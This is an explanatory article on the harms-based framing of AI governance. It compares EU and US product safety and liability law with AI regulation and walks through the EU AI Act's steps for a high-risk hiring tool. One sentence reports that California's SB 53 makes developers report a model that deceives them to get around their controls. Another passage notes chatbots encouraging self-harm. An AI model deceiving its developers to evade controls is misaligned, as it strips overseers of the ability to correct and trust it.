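# The harms-based framing of AI governance and the product safety analogy

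## How product safety law works

The harms-based framing of AI governance is a way of writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that starts with particular harms, such as a physical injury, a discriminatory refusal of a loan or a loss of privacy. A harm is damage to a person, a group, property or an interest that the law protects. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Lawmakers who take this approach require the maker of an AI system to identify the harms it could cause and reduce their risk. Governments have regulated toys, lifts and cars this way for decades, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies EU product safety procedures to the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

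People disagree about how far the method carries over to AI, especially to general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do many tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering a medical question, and other companies can build them into many different systems.

Product safety law, which AI lawmakers have borrowed from, has two parts. Product safety regulation sets the public rules that a product must meet before and while it is on sale. Product liability requires a maker or seller to compensate people injured by a defective product.

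### A toy train in the European Union

Until the 1980s European authorities tended to write technical rules in great detail, and one country's rules could keep out another country's goods. From 1985 legislators set out only the results that a product had to achieve and left technical bodies to write the specifications. The EU rebuilt this approach in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, a template for product laws. About 30 EU acts follow it, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) notes that they cover goods as different as gas appliances, pressure equipment and drones. The approach was meant to promote trade as much as safety. A toy that meets the rules can be sold in all 27 member states, and none may block it on grounds that the rules already cover.

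One example is a small painted wooden train for two-year-olds, with a pull cord and magnets that couple the carriages. The newest rules for it are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which will replace a 2009 directive on 1 August 2030. Until then the directive applies, and its sequence of steps is much the same.

The sequence starts with essential requirements, which describe results and leave the method to the maker. The general requirement is that a toy must not endanger its users or anyone else when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". It is meant to cover hazards that nobody has listed yet. Other requirements address specific hazards. Parts of a toy for children under three must be too big to swallow or inhale, and magnets must not have a size and strength that could perforate the gut. For lead, cadmium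 and several other toxic metals, the legislators aimed to set limits at half the level their scientific advisers consider safe.

Before selling the train, its maker must carry out a safety assessment. The European Union defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and the maker must examine the toy's chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards and assess a child's likely exposure to each. For the train, these hazards include paint that a child will chew, a cord that could go round a neck, wheels that could come off and magnets that could work loose. The assessment covers foreseeable misuse, such as chewing, as well as the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states for the product. The maker can't escape these duties by stating a narrower use than a parent could reasonably infer from the toy's functions, dimensions and characteristics.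 Warnings may not contradict that inferred use, so a label restricting an obvious toddler's train to older children would be no defence.

Harmonised standards turn requirements such as "too big to swallow" into measurements an engineer can test. Private standards organisations write these European technical standards at the Commission's request. Under EN 71, the main standard for toys, a tester pulls at a wheel with a set force and, if it comes off, drops it into a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, roughly the width of a small child's throat. If the part fits inside, it fails the test. Makers do not have to follow the standard, but if they do, the authorities must presume that the toy meets the essential requirements the standard covers.

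That presumption also determines who checks the toy. Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements. A toy maker who has applied harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement can do this check alone. If no such standards exist, or if the maker has followed them only in part, an outside examiner called a notified body must test a specimen. Notified bodies are usually private organisations, as Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, and a national authority vets their competence. An ordinary wooden train can therefore be sold without an outside check, while a new kind of toy needs one because there is no agreed way to test it yet. The EU is stricter about lifts, requiring a notified body's involvement in every route to market.

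After the assessment, the maker puts the CE mark on the train and files the technical documentation, which must stay available for ten years. The mark is the maker's own declaration that the toy complies, not an official approval, and by making it the maker accepts responsibility for compliance. Under the new regulation the maker must also create a digital product passport, an online record that customs systems will check for automatically when a toy arrives from abroad. The maker can then place the train on the market, which means supplying it for sale or use in the EU for the first time. Most product duties take effect at that point.

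Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that inspect products on sale, take over from here. Suppose the French authority finds that the magnets come loose after a few weeks. It evaluates the train and gives the maker a deadline to correct the fault in every train sold in the EU. If the maker does nothing, the authority can ban sales in France, order a withdrawal, which stops the trains still in the supply chain, or order a recall, which brings back those that families already have. It tells the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the other member states must act as well. The French authority also has to report whether the fault lay in the toy or in the standard, because a flawed test in the standard would let the next maker repeat the mistake. The maker must investigate complaints and alert authorities and customers as soon as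 it finds a risk.

The European Commission's evaluation of the 2009 toy safety rules found them generally effective in protecting children, but it also found that many unsafe toys remain on the market. Some of these toys plainly violate the rules, and more inspection could catch them. Others, according to the preamble to the new regulation, met every specific requirement when they went on sale but turned out to be dangerous. Authorities will be able to act against those toys too.

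Online selling has added the problem of incomplete product listings. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that more than four in ten of nearly 1,700 listings checked for childcare and gym products lacked required details. The inspectors checked the information in the listings, not the safety of the goods, but an authority that cannot find the responsible company will struggle to make it recall a product. The Commission is now reviewing the whole framework, together with the laws on standards and market surveillance, in a package that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the "European product act". According to a European Parliament document (2026), the framework proposal was expected in the third quarter of 2026.

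### Recalls, lawsuits and drug approval in the United States

Most consumer goods in the United States need no approval before sale and carry no general equivalent of the CE mark. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it gave the agency power to set standards, ban products and order recalls, but no general power to license goods in advance. Children's products are an exception, because a 2008 law, passed after a series of recalls over lead paint, requires an accredited laboratory to test them before they go on sale. In this respect, the maker of a toy train faces more outside checking in the United States than in Europe.

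For much of the rest, the threat of a lawsuit serves the purpose that assessment serves in Europe. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) sets out the reasoning. The prospect of paying for injuries is supposed to make a producer test its product and add precautions before launch, up to the point where a further precaution would cost more than the damage it averts. Injured people enforce this by suing, case by case, whereas a regulator sets one standard in advance.

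Medicines get the strictest treatment. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence from clinical trials and approved the drug. The EU has its own authorisation system for medicines, separate from the New Legislative Framework. Toy makers, by contrast, can sell a toy unless an authority steps in.

Toys and drugs are also judged by different standards. A toy must be safe however enjoyable it is, so nobody weighs the pleasure of a toy train against the risk of choking. Drug regulators do weigh benefit against risk, because nearly every effective drug harms someone. They tolerate side effects in a cancer treatment that they would never accept in a cold remedy.

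Even this much scrutiny leaves much unknown at approval. Sharkey considers it almost certain that new evidence of risk will emerge once a drug reaches a larger and more varied population than the trials did. Makers of brand-name drugs must therefore keep monitoring them and add a warning to the label as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard. The US Supreme Court has observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers know more about their own products, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards. Regulators may then tighten requirements in response to what comes out in court. So even for the most heavily vetted products, knowledge of the dangers comes partly from liability and from injuries that have already happened.

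### Liability for defective products

In the 19th century, an American injured by a faulty product could generally sue only the business that had sold it to them, a rule that protected carmakers that sold through dealers. That changed in 1916 with *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against the manufacturer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Sharkey attributes the change to the car itself, which had exposed the public to danger on a scale that courts had not considered in earlier cases.

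By the middle of the 20th century, mass production had left customers with no contact with the factory and no way of finding out what had gone wrong inside it. Under the older rule, an injured person still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. Courts began to impose strict liability, which does not require that proof. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, adopted strict liability in 1965. Judges reasoned that the manufacturer is in the best position to prevent accidents and can spread the cost of those that remain through insurance or slightly higher prices.

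Courts distinguish three kinds of defect, and the toy train can have any of them. A train with a magnet that someone forgot to glue has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its blueprint. If the blueprint itself makes the sockets too shallow to hold the magnets, the train has a design defect, and every copy is dangerous even if the factory follows the blueprint exactly. The third kind is a failure to warn. The magnets may hold in normal play, but a child who gets two out and swallows them will need surgery. Few parents would guess this, so the train is defective if the box doesn't warn them.

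In the United States, strict liability still applies in full mainly to manufacturing defects. For design defects, most courts use a "risk-utility" test, in which the jury decides whether the design's good features outweigh the bad. The third *Restatement* (1998) would also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the benefits while lowering the risk, but few courts have adopted a rule that demanding. Warnings are judged by whether they were reasonable. A plaintiff who sues over a design or a warning therefore has to argue something close to carelessness. European law has held producers strictly liable since a 1985 directive. Under its single test for every kind of defect, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. In both the United States and Europe, complying with safety regulations helps the manufacturer's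 case but does not usually defeat the claim.

### Five assumptions

Product safety law suits a toy train because of five facts about toy trains so obvious that nobody writes them down.

1. The product is a bounded object. EU toy law deals in "toy models", groups of toys with one manufacturer, a uniform design and the same materials and processes, so a finding about one specimen holds for the rest. If someone changes the product enough, it counts as new and the assessment starts again. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's note on the Commission's guidance, lists the signs of such a change, among them a new purpose or level of performance that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and a hazard that has altered or a risk that has grown. Software makes the boundary harder to hold, because its maker can rewrite it after sale. Another firm's note, CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, treats most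 updates as maintenance, but not one that changes the intended functions in a way the maker had not anticipated. The EU has brought software into the framework all the same, through its Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) dates the first reporting duties under that act from 11 September 2026.

2. The use is known in advance. A two-year-old can pull the train, chew it, throw it and stand on it, and a competent designer can list most of what remains. The estimate of risk depends on that list. Without some idea of who will use a product and for what, there is no way to put a probability or a severity on anything.

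3. A test before sale predicts performance afterwards. A wheel that withstands the pull in the laboratory should withstand it in the nursery, since wood and glue behave the same way in both. The toys that passed and then proved dangerous show that this can fail even for simple objects, and drug regulators rely on it only provisionally.

4. Harm follows sale. A train in the maker's workshop threatens no child, so the law can put its gate at the point of sale and leave development alone. EU rules even let a maker exhibit a non-compliant toy at a trade fair, as long as a sign says that it does not comply and is not yet for sale. Recall depends on something further, namely that the first injuries will be few enough to learn from and that the authorities can still get the product back.

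5. There is an identifiable maker. The EU makes conformity assessment the duty of the manufacturer alone, as the party that knows the design and the production process, and it requires every business in the supply chain to be able to name its supplier for ten years. Anyone who substantially modifies a toy and then sells it takes on the manufacturer's duties. Responsibility can blur even for heavy machinery. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a company that had supplied bare-metal turbines could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company added later. It blurs more when the maker is abroad and the buyer has dealt only with a website. According to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026), the Commission was drafting a law in September that would make online marketplaces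 liable as well.

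## Why AI rules came to be built around harms

Governments began by agreeing on values for AI rather than regulating it like a consumer product. In 2019 more than 40 governments signed up to the AI Principles of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies), which call for fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. Such principles do not specify what a company would have to do differently. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, describes how countries and international bodies then moved on to frameworks and laws that tell developers and users of AI what practices to adopt. To write these rules, lawmakers needed to know what they were trying to prevent, and by then they had cases of harm to cite.

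### A crash, a hiring program and a waiting list

Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) uses three such cases to explain how lawmakers in the United States and Europe arrived at similar rules.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car warned its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Investigators found that she had been streaming a video on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

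Kaminski gives a second account of the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Drivers alone on long shifts got bored and looked at their phones, as people tend to do when a machine seems to be working well. Uber had also overridden the Volvo's own automatic braking, and Volvo's tests showed that with the braking on, the car would have avoided the crash 17 times out of 20. A regulator who wanted fewer deaths would care more about these decisions than about Vasquez's conduct.

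In the hiring case, Amazon built a program in 2014 to pick out promising job applicants. Amazon's engineers trained it on ten years of CVs, most of the successful ones from men. In 2015 they noticed that the program marked down any CV containing the word "women's", and the company decided not to use it.

American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to find very sick patients who would benefit from extra help. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* that it used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The error cut the number of Black patients it picked out by more than half.

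Any of these people could in theory sue, but a patient whom the software has passed over probably doesn't know that the extra help exists, let alone why nobody offered it. The fault also lay in the data or the design, so it affected everyone the system dealt with. Fixing it once, in advance, looked better than waiting for each person to sue.

### Agreement on risk, and four versions of it

Kaminski compared five sets of rules: the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the draft AI Act, two American bills that had not passed, and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of the bills, from Washington state, was mostly about discrimination, while the draft AI Act covered health, safety and fundamental rights, and NIST's list of harms ranges from biased outputs to environmental damage. All five, though, are meant to reduce inaccuracy and bias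 before anyone is harmed, an approach Kaminski calls risk regulation.

The arguments for risk regulation start with the weaknesses of lawsuits. An opaque system makes it hard to prove what caused an injury, and expert witnesses are expensive. A programmer may not have been able to foresee what the software would do. Some harms take years to appear, or are spread so thinly that nobody has enough at stake to sue. Others involve a trade-off for the whole of society, such as efficiency against fairness, which a judge deciding between two parties is badly placed to make. A rule that applies before harm occurs avoids many of these problems, because the regulator can require a better design without first proving who injured whom. Kaminski has made some of these arguments and still finds many of them convincing, though she thinks risk regulation gives more weight to harms that are easy to count.

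Industry had its own reasons to like risk-based regulation. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought too much regulation was holding business back. If regulators concentrated on the most dangerous firms, they could leave the rest alone.

Lawmakers who agree on regulating risk may still want quite different things from it. Kaminski separates four models.

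1. Quantitative risk assessment grew up in US federal agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials must measure a harm before they regulate it, and they usually weigh the cost of a rule against its benefits.

2. Democratic oversight has its model in the National Environmental Policy Act. Before a project covered by that law begins, those responsible must publish a study of its effects on the environment, so that the public can argue about it. The law doesn't oblige them to pick the least damaging option.

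3. Allocation of regulators' effort comes from a 2005 British government review, the Hampton Report. The regulator decides how much risk to tolerate, scores firms or activities as high, medium or low, and sends its inspectors where the scores are highest. The EU AI Act, with its tiers of risk, is a descendant.

4. Enterprise risk management is what companies do for themselves, to avoid lawsuits, fines and lost customers. They keep looking for risks and reducing them for as long as a product is in use.

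The NIST framework belongs to the fourth model. A congressional committee asked for it in 2021, and NIST published the first full version in January 2023 after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It divides risk management into four functions. A company that follows it decides who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there ("map"), tests for those problems ("measure") and deals with the worst of them ("manage"), and it repeats the process as the system changes. NIST sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, so each company chooses its own.

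These models can conflict. Suppose an employer writes an impact assessment for a new hiring tool. Under democratic oversight, the employer would publish the assessment, and applicants could object to its contents. Under enterprise risk management, the employer would keep it internal, and staff might be franker about the tool's faults because no outsider would read it. A campaigner who complains about the secrecy and a manager who defends it may both be right, since they want the assessment to serve different purposes.

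### How to score a hiring tool

Some hiring tools count an applicant's keystrokes per minute as a sign of productivity. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, warned employers about this feature in 2022. In the terms of toy safety law, the typing measure is a hazard. The harm occurs when the tool rejects a well-qualified accountant because arthritis slows her typing. The simplest way to score the risk is to multiply the probability of that rejection by its severity:

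risk = probability × severity

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume 10,000 applicants a year and a severity scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (the worst thing a hiring tool could do to someone).

| Harm | People affected per year | Probability | Severity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly rejects someone because of a disability | 50 | 0.5% | 40 | 0.20 |
| The tool crashes and the applicant has to start again | 800 | 8% | 1 | 0.08 |
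| The tool leaks an applicant's personal file | 10 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 |

The employer would start with the disability problem. Suppose it drops the typing measure and wrongful rejections fall from 50 a year to 10. The probability is then 0.1% and the score is 0.04, so the crashes become the most pressing problem.

The arithmetic is simple, but people can disagree about the inputs. Someone who rated a lost chance of a job at 10 instead of 40 would get a score of 0.05 for the disability problem and fix the crashes first, and no laboratory test could settle who was right. The score also depends on which applicants the employer averages over. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants have a condition that slows their typing, and the tool wrongly rejects 50 of them. That is one in ten of the applicants with the condition, but only one in 200 of all applicants.

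Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate either the probability of a bad outcome or its impact. A risk score for such a technology would be a guess, even if it looked precise.

### Three lists of harms

An employer can only score the harms it has thought of, so researchers have drawn up lists. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the main ones.

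The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sorts cases by what happened to the victim. It separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harms that have occurred from those that may occur. Its categories include physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. They don't cover why the system failed, so researchers who want to know that need a different classification.

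The MIT AI Risk Repository has seven domains and 24 subdomains. It is broader than CSET's list and includes misinformation and socioeconomic and environmental damage. But it mixes harms, such as "discrimination and toxicity", with causes, such as "malicious actors".

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for US state lawmakers, gives a third list, with six categories: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. It omits environmental damage and disputes over copyrighted training material because it covers harms from using AI, not from making it. The Uber crash, in which Herzberg died because a car didn't stop, doesn't clearly fit any of the six categories, since the physical dangers the guide mentions are mostly weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

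These choices affect which harms look common. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least US$28 million from more than 20,000 victims. The scam is a financial loss on CSET's list, would probably fall under malicious actors on MIT's, and could be either misinformation or a security threat on LawAI's. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports that, of 1,498 incidents MIT had sorted by June 2026, 567 involved malicious actors, 243 discrimination and toxicity, and 24 socioeconomic and environmental harms. Sorting the same incidents by what the victims lost would produce a different ranking. Sidhu and colleagues don't see this variety as a fault, because different lists are useful for different questions.

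### What the incident databases count

Two public databases collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors decide which events qualify as harms or near misses. Most submissions are news articles supplied by a small group of volunteers. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions so far. Several reports may describe one event, so the 5,499 reports on file in March 2026 covered 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The pace is rising, from 108 new incidents listed for the three months to January 2026 to 148 for the three months to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), a series on the database's blog.

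The other database is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD uses "hazard" more loosely than a toy inspector would, for any event that could plausibly lead to an incident. On 5 December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries, over 700 more than on the OECD's page of 10 November. The latest entries included a Bitcoin sell-off, listed twice, that news reports blamed on fears that AI would break the currency's cryptography. They also included an investor's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, which was labelled a hazard.

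Neither total says how dangerous AI is. For one thing, the entries are not comparable units. The Taiwanese scam is one entry in the AI Incident Database, and so is a driverless bus in Japan that scraped a stone wall in November without hurting anyone. For another, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

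If the count doubles, people may be using AI twice as much, the systems may have become twice as harmful, or journalists may have become twice as interested. A safety regulator mainly needs to know how much more harmful the systems have become, and to work that out, someone has to estimate the changes in use and in journalists' interest.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users turn to them for support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an apparent sixfold rise. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which about 2.4 million and 4 million included a bad response. The number of conversations with a bad response therefore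 grew by two thirds, while their share fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough and assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After accounting for their uncertainty, the researchers put the chance that chatbots had become safer per conversation as use grew at 59%, and the chance that the data support no conclusion at 32%.

The share of harms that get recorded is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on what makes the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that sudden events that could end up in court are reported more than harms that build up slowly or in private. The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that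 public excitement about AI brings in more reports, while individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. If a lender's software gives everyone in a poor district a lower rating, the news may never cover it. MIT's 24 socioeconomic and environmental incidents are therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare.

### The case for starting from harm

Building rules around harms is attractive partly because harms leave records, even if patchy ones, that people can check. There is no similar way to check whether a company has been "responsible". Investigators could reconstruct Herzberg's death almost second by second, and researchers could compare the health algorithm's scores with patients' actual illnesses and say how many people it had missed.

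The law also has established ways to deal with injuries. When the employment commission warned about typing speeds, it was applying the Americans with Disabilities Act, which Congress passed in 1990 without hiring software in mind. Under the act, an employer may not screen out a disabled applicant who could do the job with reasonable adjustments, whether a manager or a program does the screening.

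LawAI also argues, on practical grounds, that naming the harm first makes it easier to see who could prevent it and how. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the press tends to call all of them "AI legislation". Colorado's 2024 act was written to stop biased decisions about things like jobs and loans, while a 2025 California law, SB 53, deals with catastrophes that the most capable models might cause. A legislator who thinks of both as "the AI bill" may believe that one law can do everything.

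Rules about harms also have a political advantage, because people who disagree sharply about where AI is going can still support them. Someone who expects AI to remain ordinary software and someone who expects it to escape human control can both vote for a rule against hiring tools that reject disabled people.

### Other places to start

A rights-based approach starts from what people are owed. An applicant might have a right to correct the data a hiring tool holds on her, or to have a person reconsider its decision, even if the tool is accurate and would have rejected her anyway. She doesn't have to show a measurable loss, but she does have to know about the right and use it. The GDPR combines individual rights with risk regulation. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, one of the two American bills that Kaminski studied, would have made companies report whether they let people contest a decision,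 but would not have required them to allow it.

Other people start from capabilities, meaning what a model can do. They would care little about a hiring tool and a great deal about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their main argument, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that acting when a model is trained or released reduces the risk from everything people later do with it. This is appealing for disasters that must not happen even once, since there will be no earlier incident reports to learn from.

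The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 differ in what companies must report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, provided this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

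The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sides mostly with the critics of this approach. It argues that making one component less hazardous may not reduce harm, because harm comes from the way people, organisations and technology interact. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system around New Orleans, but crumbling infrastructure and run-down public services had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levee. Similarly, a filter on a chatbot's answers may work in testing but become less effective over a very long conversation with a distressed user. This is a good reason not to rely on fixing models alone, but a weaker reason to leave a dangerous capability in place, since the levee did need rebuilding.

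A third group asks who gains power over whom. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) argues that AI is profitable because companies can watch people endlessly and because workers have lost the strength to resist. On this view, an unbiased hiring tool could still be bad if it lets employers learn more about applicants without giving applicants any more say.

### Does "AI safety" crowd out present harms?

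Chen was writing when the phrase "AI safety" had suddenly become popular. In November 2023, as the UK hosted a summit on AI safety, US Vice President Kamala Harris described AI risk as covering threats to humanity as a whole as well as threats to individuals and communities. Talking about harm had the political advantage of bringing the concerns of two opposing camps under one heading. Chen thought this was smart politics but also risky, because campaigners who accept "safety" as the goal may find that they can ask only for audits, standards and reports. As a precedent, he cites the Truman administration, which presented protection from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". He follows the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account, in which reformers ended up modernising the police and the American prison population grew.

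Deepak P. (2024) raises a related concern in *AI Safety* about harms that nobody can see. If software rejects a woman for reasons correlated with her sex and gives no explanation, she has no proof of discrimination and may not even suspect it. A government that treats safety as the absence of visible accidents could certify that software as safe. He also sees a shift in the EU's emphasis, from mainly the safety of people in the 2021 draft of the AI Act to AI that "is safe" in a 2023 press release. This is weak evidence of a shift, because the finished Act still defines serious incidents by their effects on people and their rights.

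American legislatures have since passed many laws on present harms, which fits poorly with the broad claim that talk of catastrophe pushes those harms off the agenda. According to LawAI, nearly every state has banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, and over half restrict deceptive AI in election campaigns. Illinois also has a law on discriminatory AI in hiring.

Chen's narrower point is better supported. These laws forbid particular uses or require checks and labels, and few change who holds power at work. LawAI cites an early attempt to deal with AI's economic effects, a Tennessee act that gives artists rights over AI copies of their voices, but considers broader legislation unlikely in the near future.

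## The case for checking AI systems as products before sale

The EU AI Act goes further than most American state laws on AI. The developer of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must show that the system meets a list of legal requirements before selling it.

### The argument for checking first

Suppose 300 employers buy the same program for ranking job applications, and it marks down people who took time off to raise children. The rejected applicants won't know, and neither will most of the employers. Amazon's engineers noticed a similar fault in the company's own program, but a less careful company might never check. Supporters of product-style rules want the law to require every company to check for such faults before any applicant loses a job because of them.

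The developer is the obvious party to check a hiring program before sale. It has the data behind the program's rankings and can retrain the program, and one correction fixes the problem for all 300 employers. An applicant sees only a rejection, while an employer sees the rankings but not the data, and couldn't retrain the program even if the rankings seemed odd.

Checking AI systems before sale also creates evidence. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* notes that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly. If developers have to record what data they used, what they tested and what they found, an inspector can demand those records years later. Without that duty, an inspector who follows up a complaint may find no records.

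Many of the institutions needed to check AI systems before sale already exist. EU countries have inspectors, testing bodies and courts that know what a CE mark means, whereas a new AI agency would take years to build. A small firm also needs only one technical file to sell in all 27 countries. How much protection this gives depends on the inspectors, and many unsafe toys are still on sale in Europe.

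### Why the Commission chose product law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows laws against discrimination, but only if every member government agrees. The Commission proposed a broad equality directive under that article in 2008, and it had still not been adopted more than 15 years later.

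Article 114 is much easier to use. It lets the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely, and it is the usual basis for product law. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, which could have split the market. The Commission therefore had a good legal argument for one European law, as long as the law was about putting AI systems on the market. That condition mattered because in 2000 the EU's Court of Justice had struck down a ban on tobacco advertising that did too little for trade. Lawmakers also relied on Article 16, on personal data, for the parts of the AI Act that restrict police use of facial recognition.

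The Commission also wanted Europeans to use more AI. The Act's official aims include promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI", and the Commission reasons that people will use AI more if they can trust it. A hospital may be more willing to buy a program if its developer has checked it and is accountable for the result. But if the checks turn out to be slow and expensive, lawmakers who want wider use have a reason to postpone them, as they did in 2026.

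### Banned practices and the high-risk class

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a provider, the developer that markets a system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it. A provider that sells in the EU must comply even if it is based in California, according to the scope article in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

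The Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented.

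This newest ban borrows from product safety, where a toy maker has to plan for foreseeable behavior such as a child chewing the toy. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make the prohibited images. A provider can also break it by selling an ordinary image generator, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them.

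The next class is high-risk, and an AI system can fall into it in two ways. The first is to be a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or to be such a product itself, if existing law requires an outside assessment of that product. The second is to have a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics (identifying or classifying people by their bodies), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

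Some systems in those areas are not high-risk. A provider can exempt a system that does only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard layout, but must document its reasons and register the system. It can't exempt a system that profiles people. The line is hard to draw, so the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026. They were still a draft in June, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

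Some systems below the high-risk class are subject only to transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine. Most other systems are subject to no comparable duties under the Act. If they are part of a consumer product, general product safety law applies "as a safety net", according to *Recital 166* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu). General-purpose models have a separate set of rules.

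### A CV-screening tool from design to sale

A 20-person company in Ghent might build a program to rank CVs for hospitals hiring nurses. The tool would be high-risk because the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and ranking people by their likely performance is profiling. From 2 December 2027, when the duties for listed uses apply, the company would have to take the following steps.

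The developer of a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs begins with that intended purpose. It identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from that use and from foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital using the tool to decide which nurses to dismiss. It then reduces those risks as far as it can through design and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to choose its metrics and pass marks before testing, so it can't run 20 tests and report only the best result.

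The Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Amazon's program learned from CVs that came mostly from men. A nursing tool could have the opposite problem and learn to mark men down. The company must look for biases like this and correct them. To find some of them, it needs sensitive facts about applicants, such as ethnicity or disability, which data protection law normally bars it from using. The Act permits this if it is strictly necessary and the company follows strict safeguards.

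The tool must keep logs automatically, and the people using it must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and switch it off. The company must account in its design for people's tendency to trust machines too much, which contributed to the Uber crash in Arizona. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy and known risks.

The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, complaints and later changes. A firm of this size can use a simplified version.

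The company's own staff then carry out the conformity assessment, with no outside reviewer. They check the quality system against the Act, review the technical documentation and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool match that documentation. The company signs a declaration that the tool complies, adds the CE mark, enters the tool in an EU database and puts it on sale. It must keep the paperwork for ten years.

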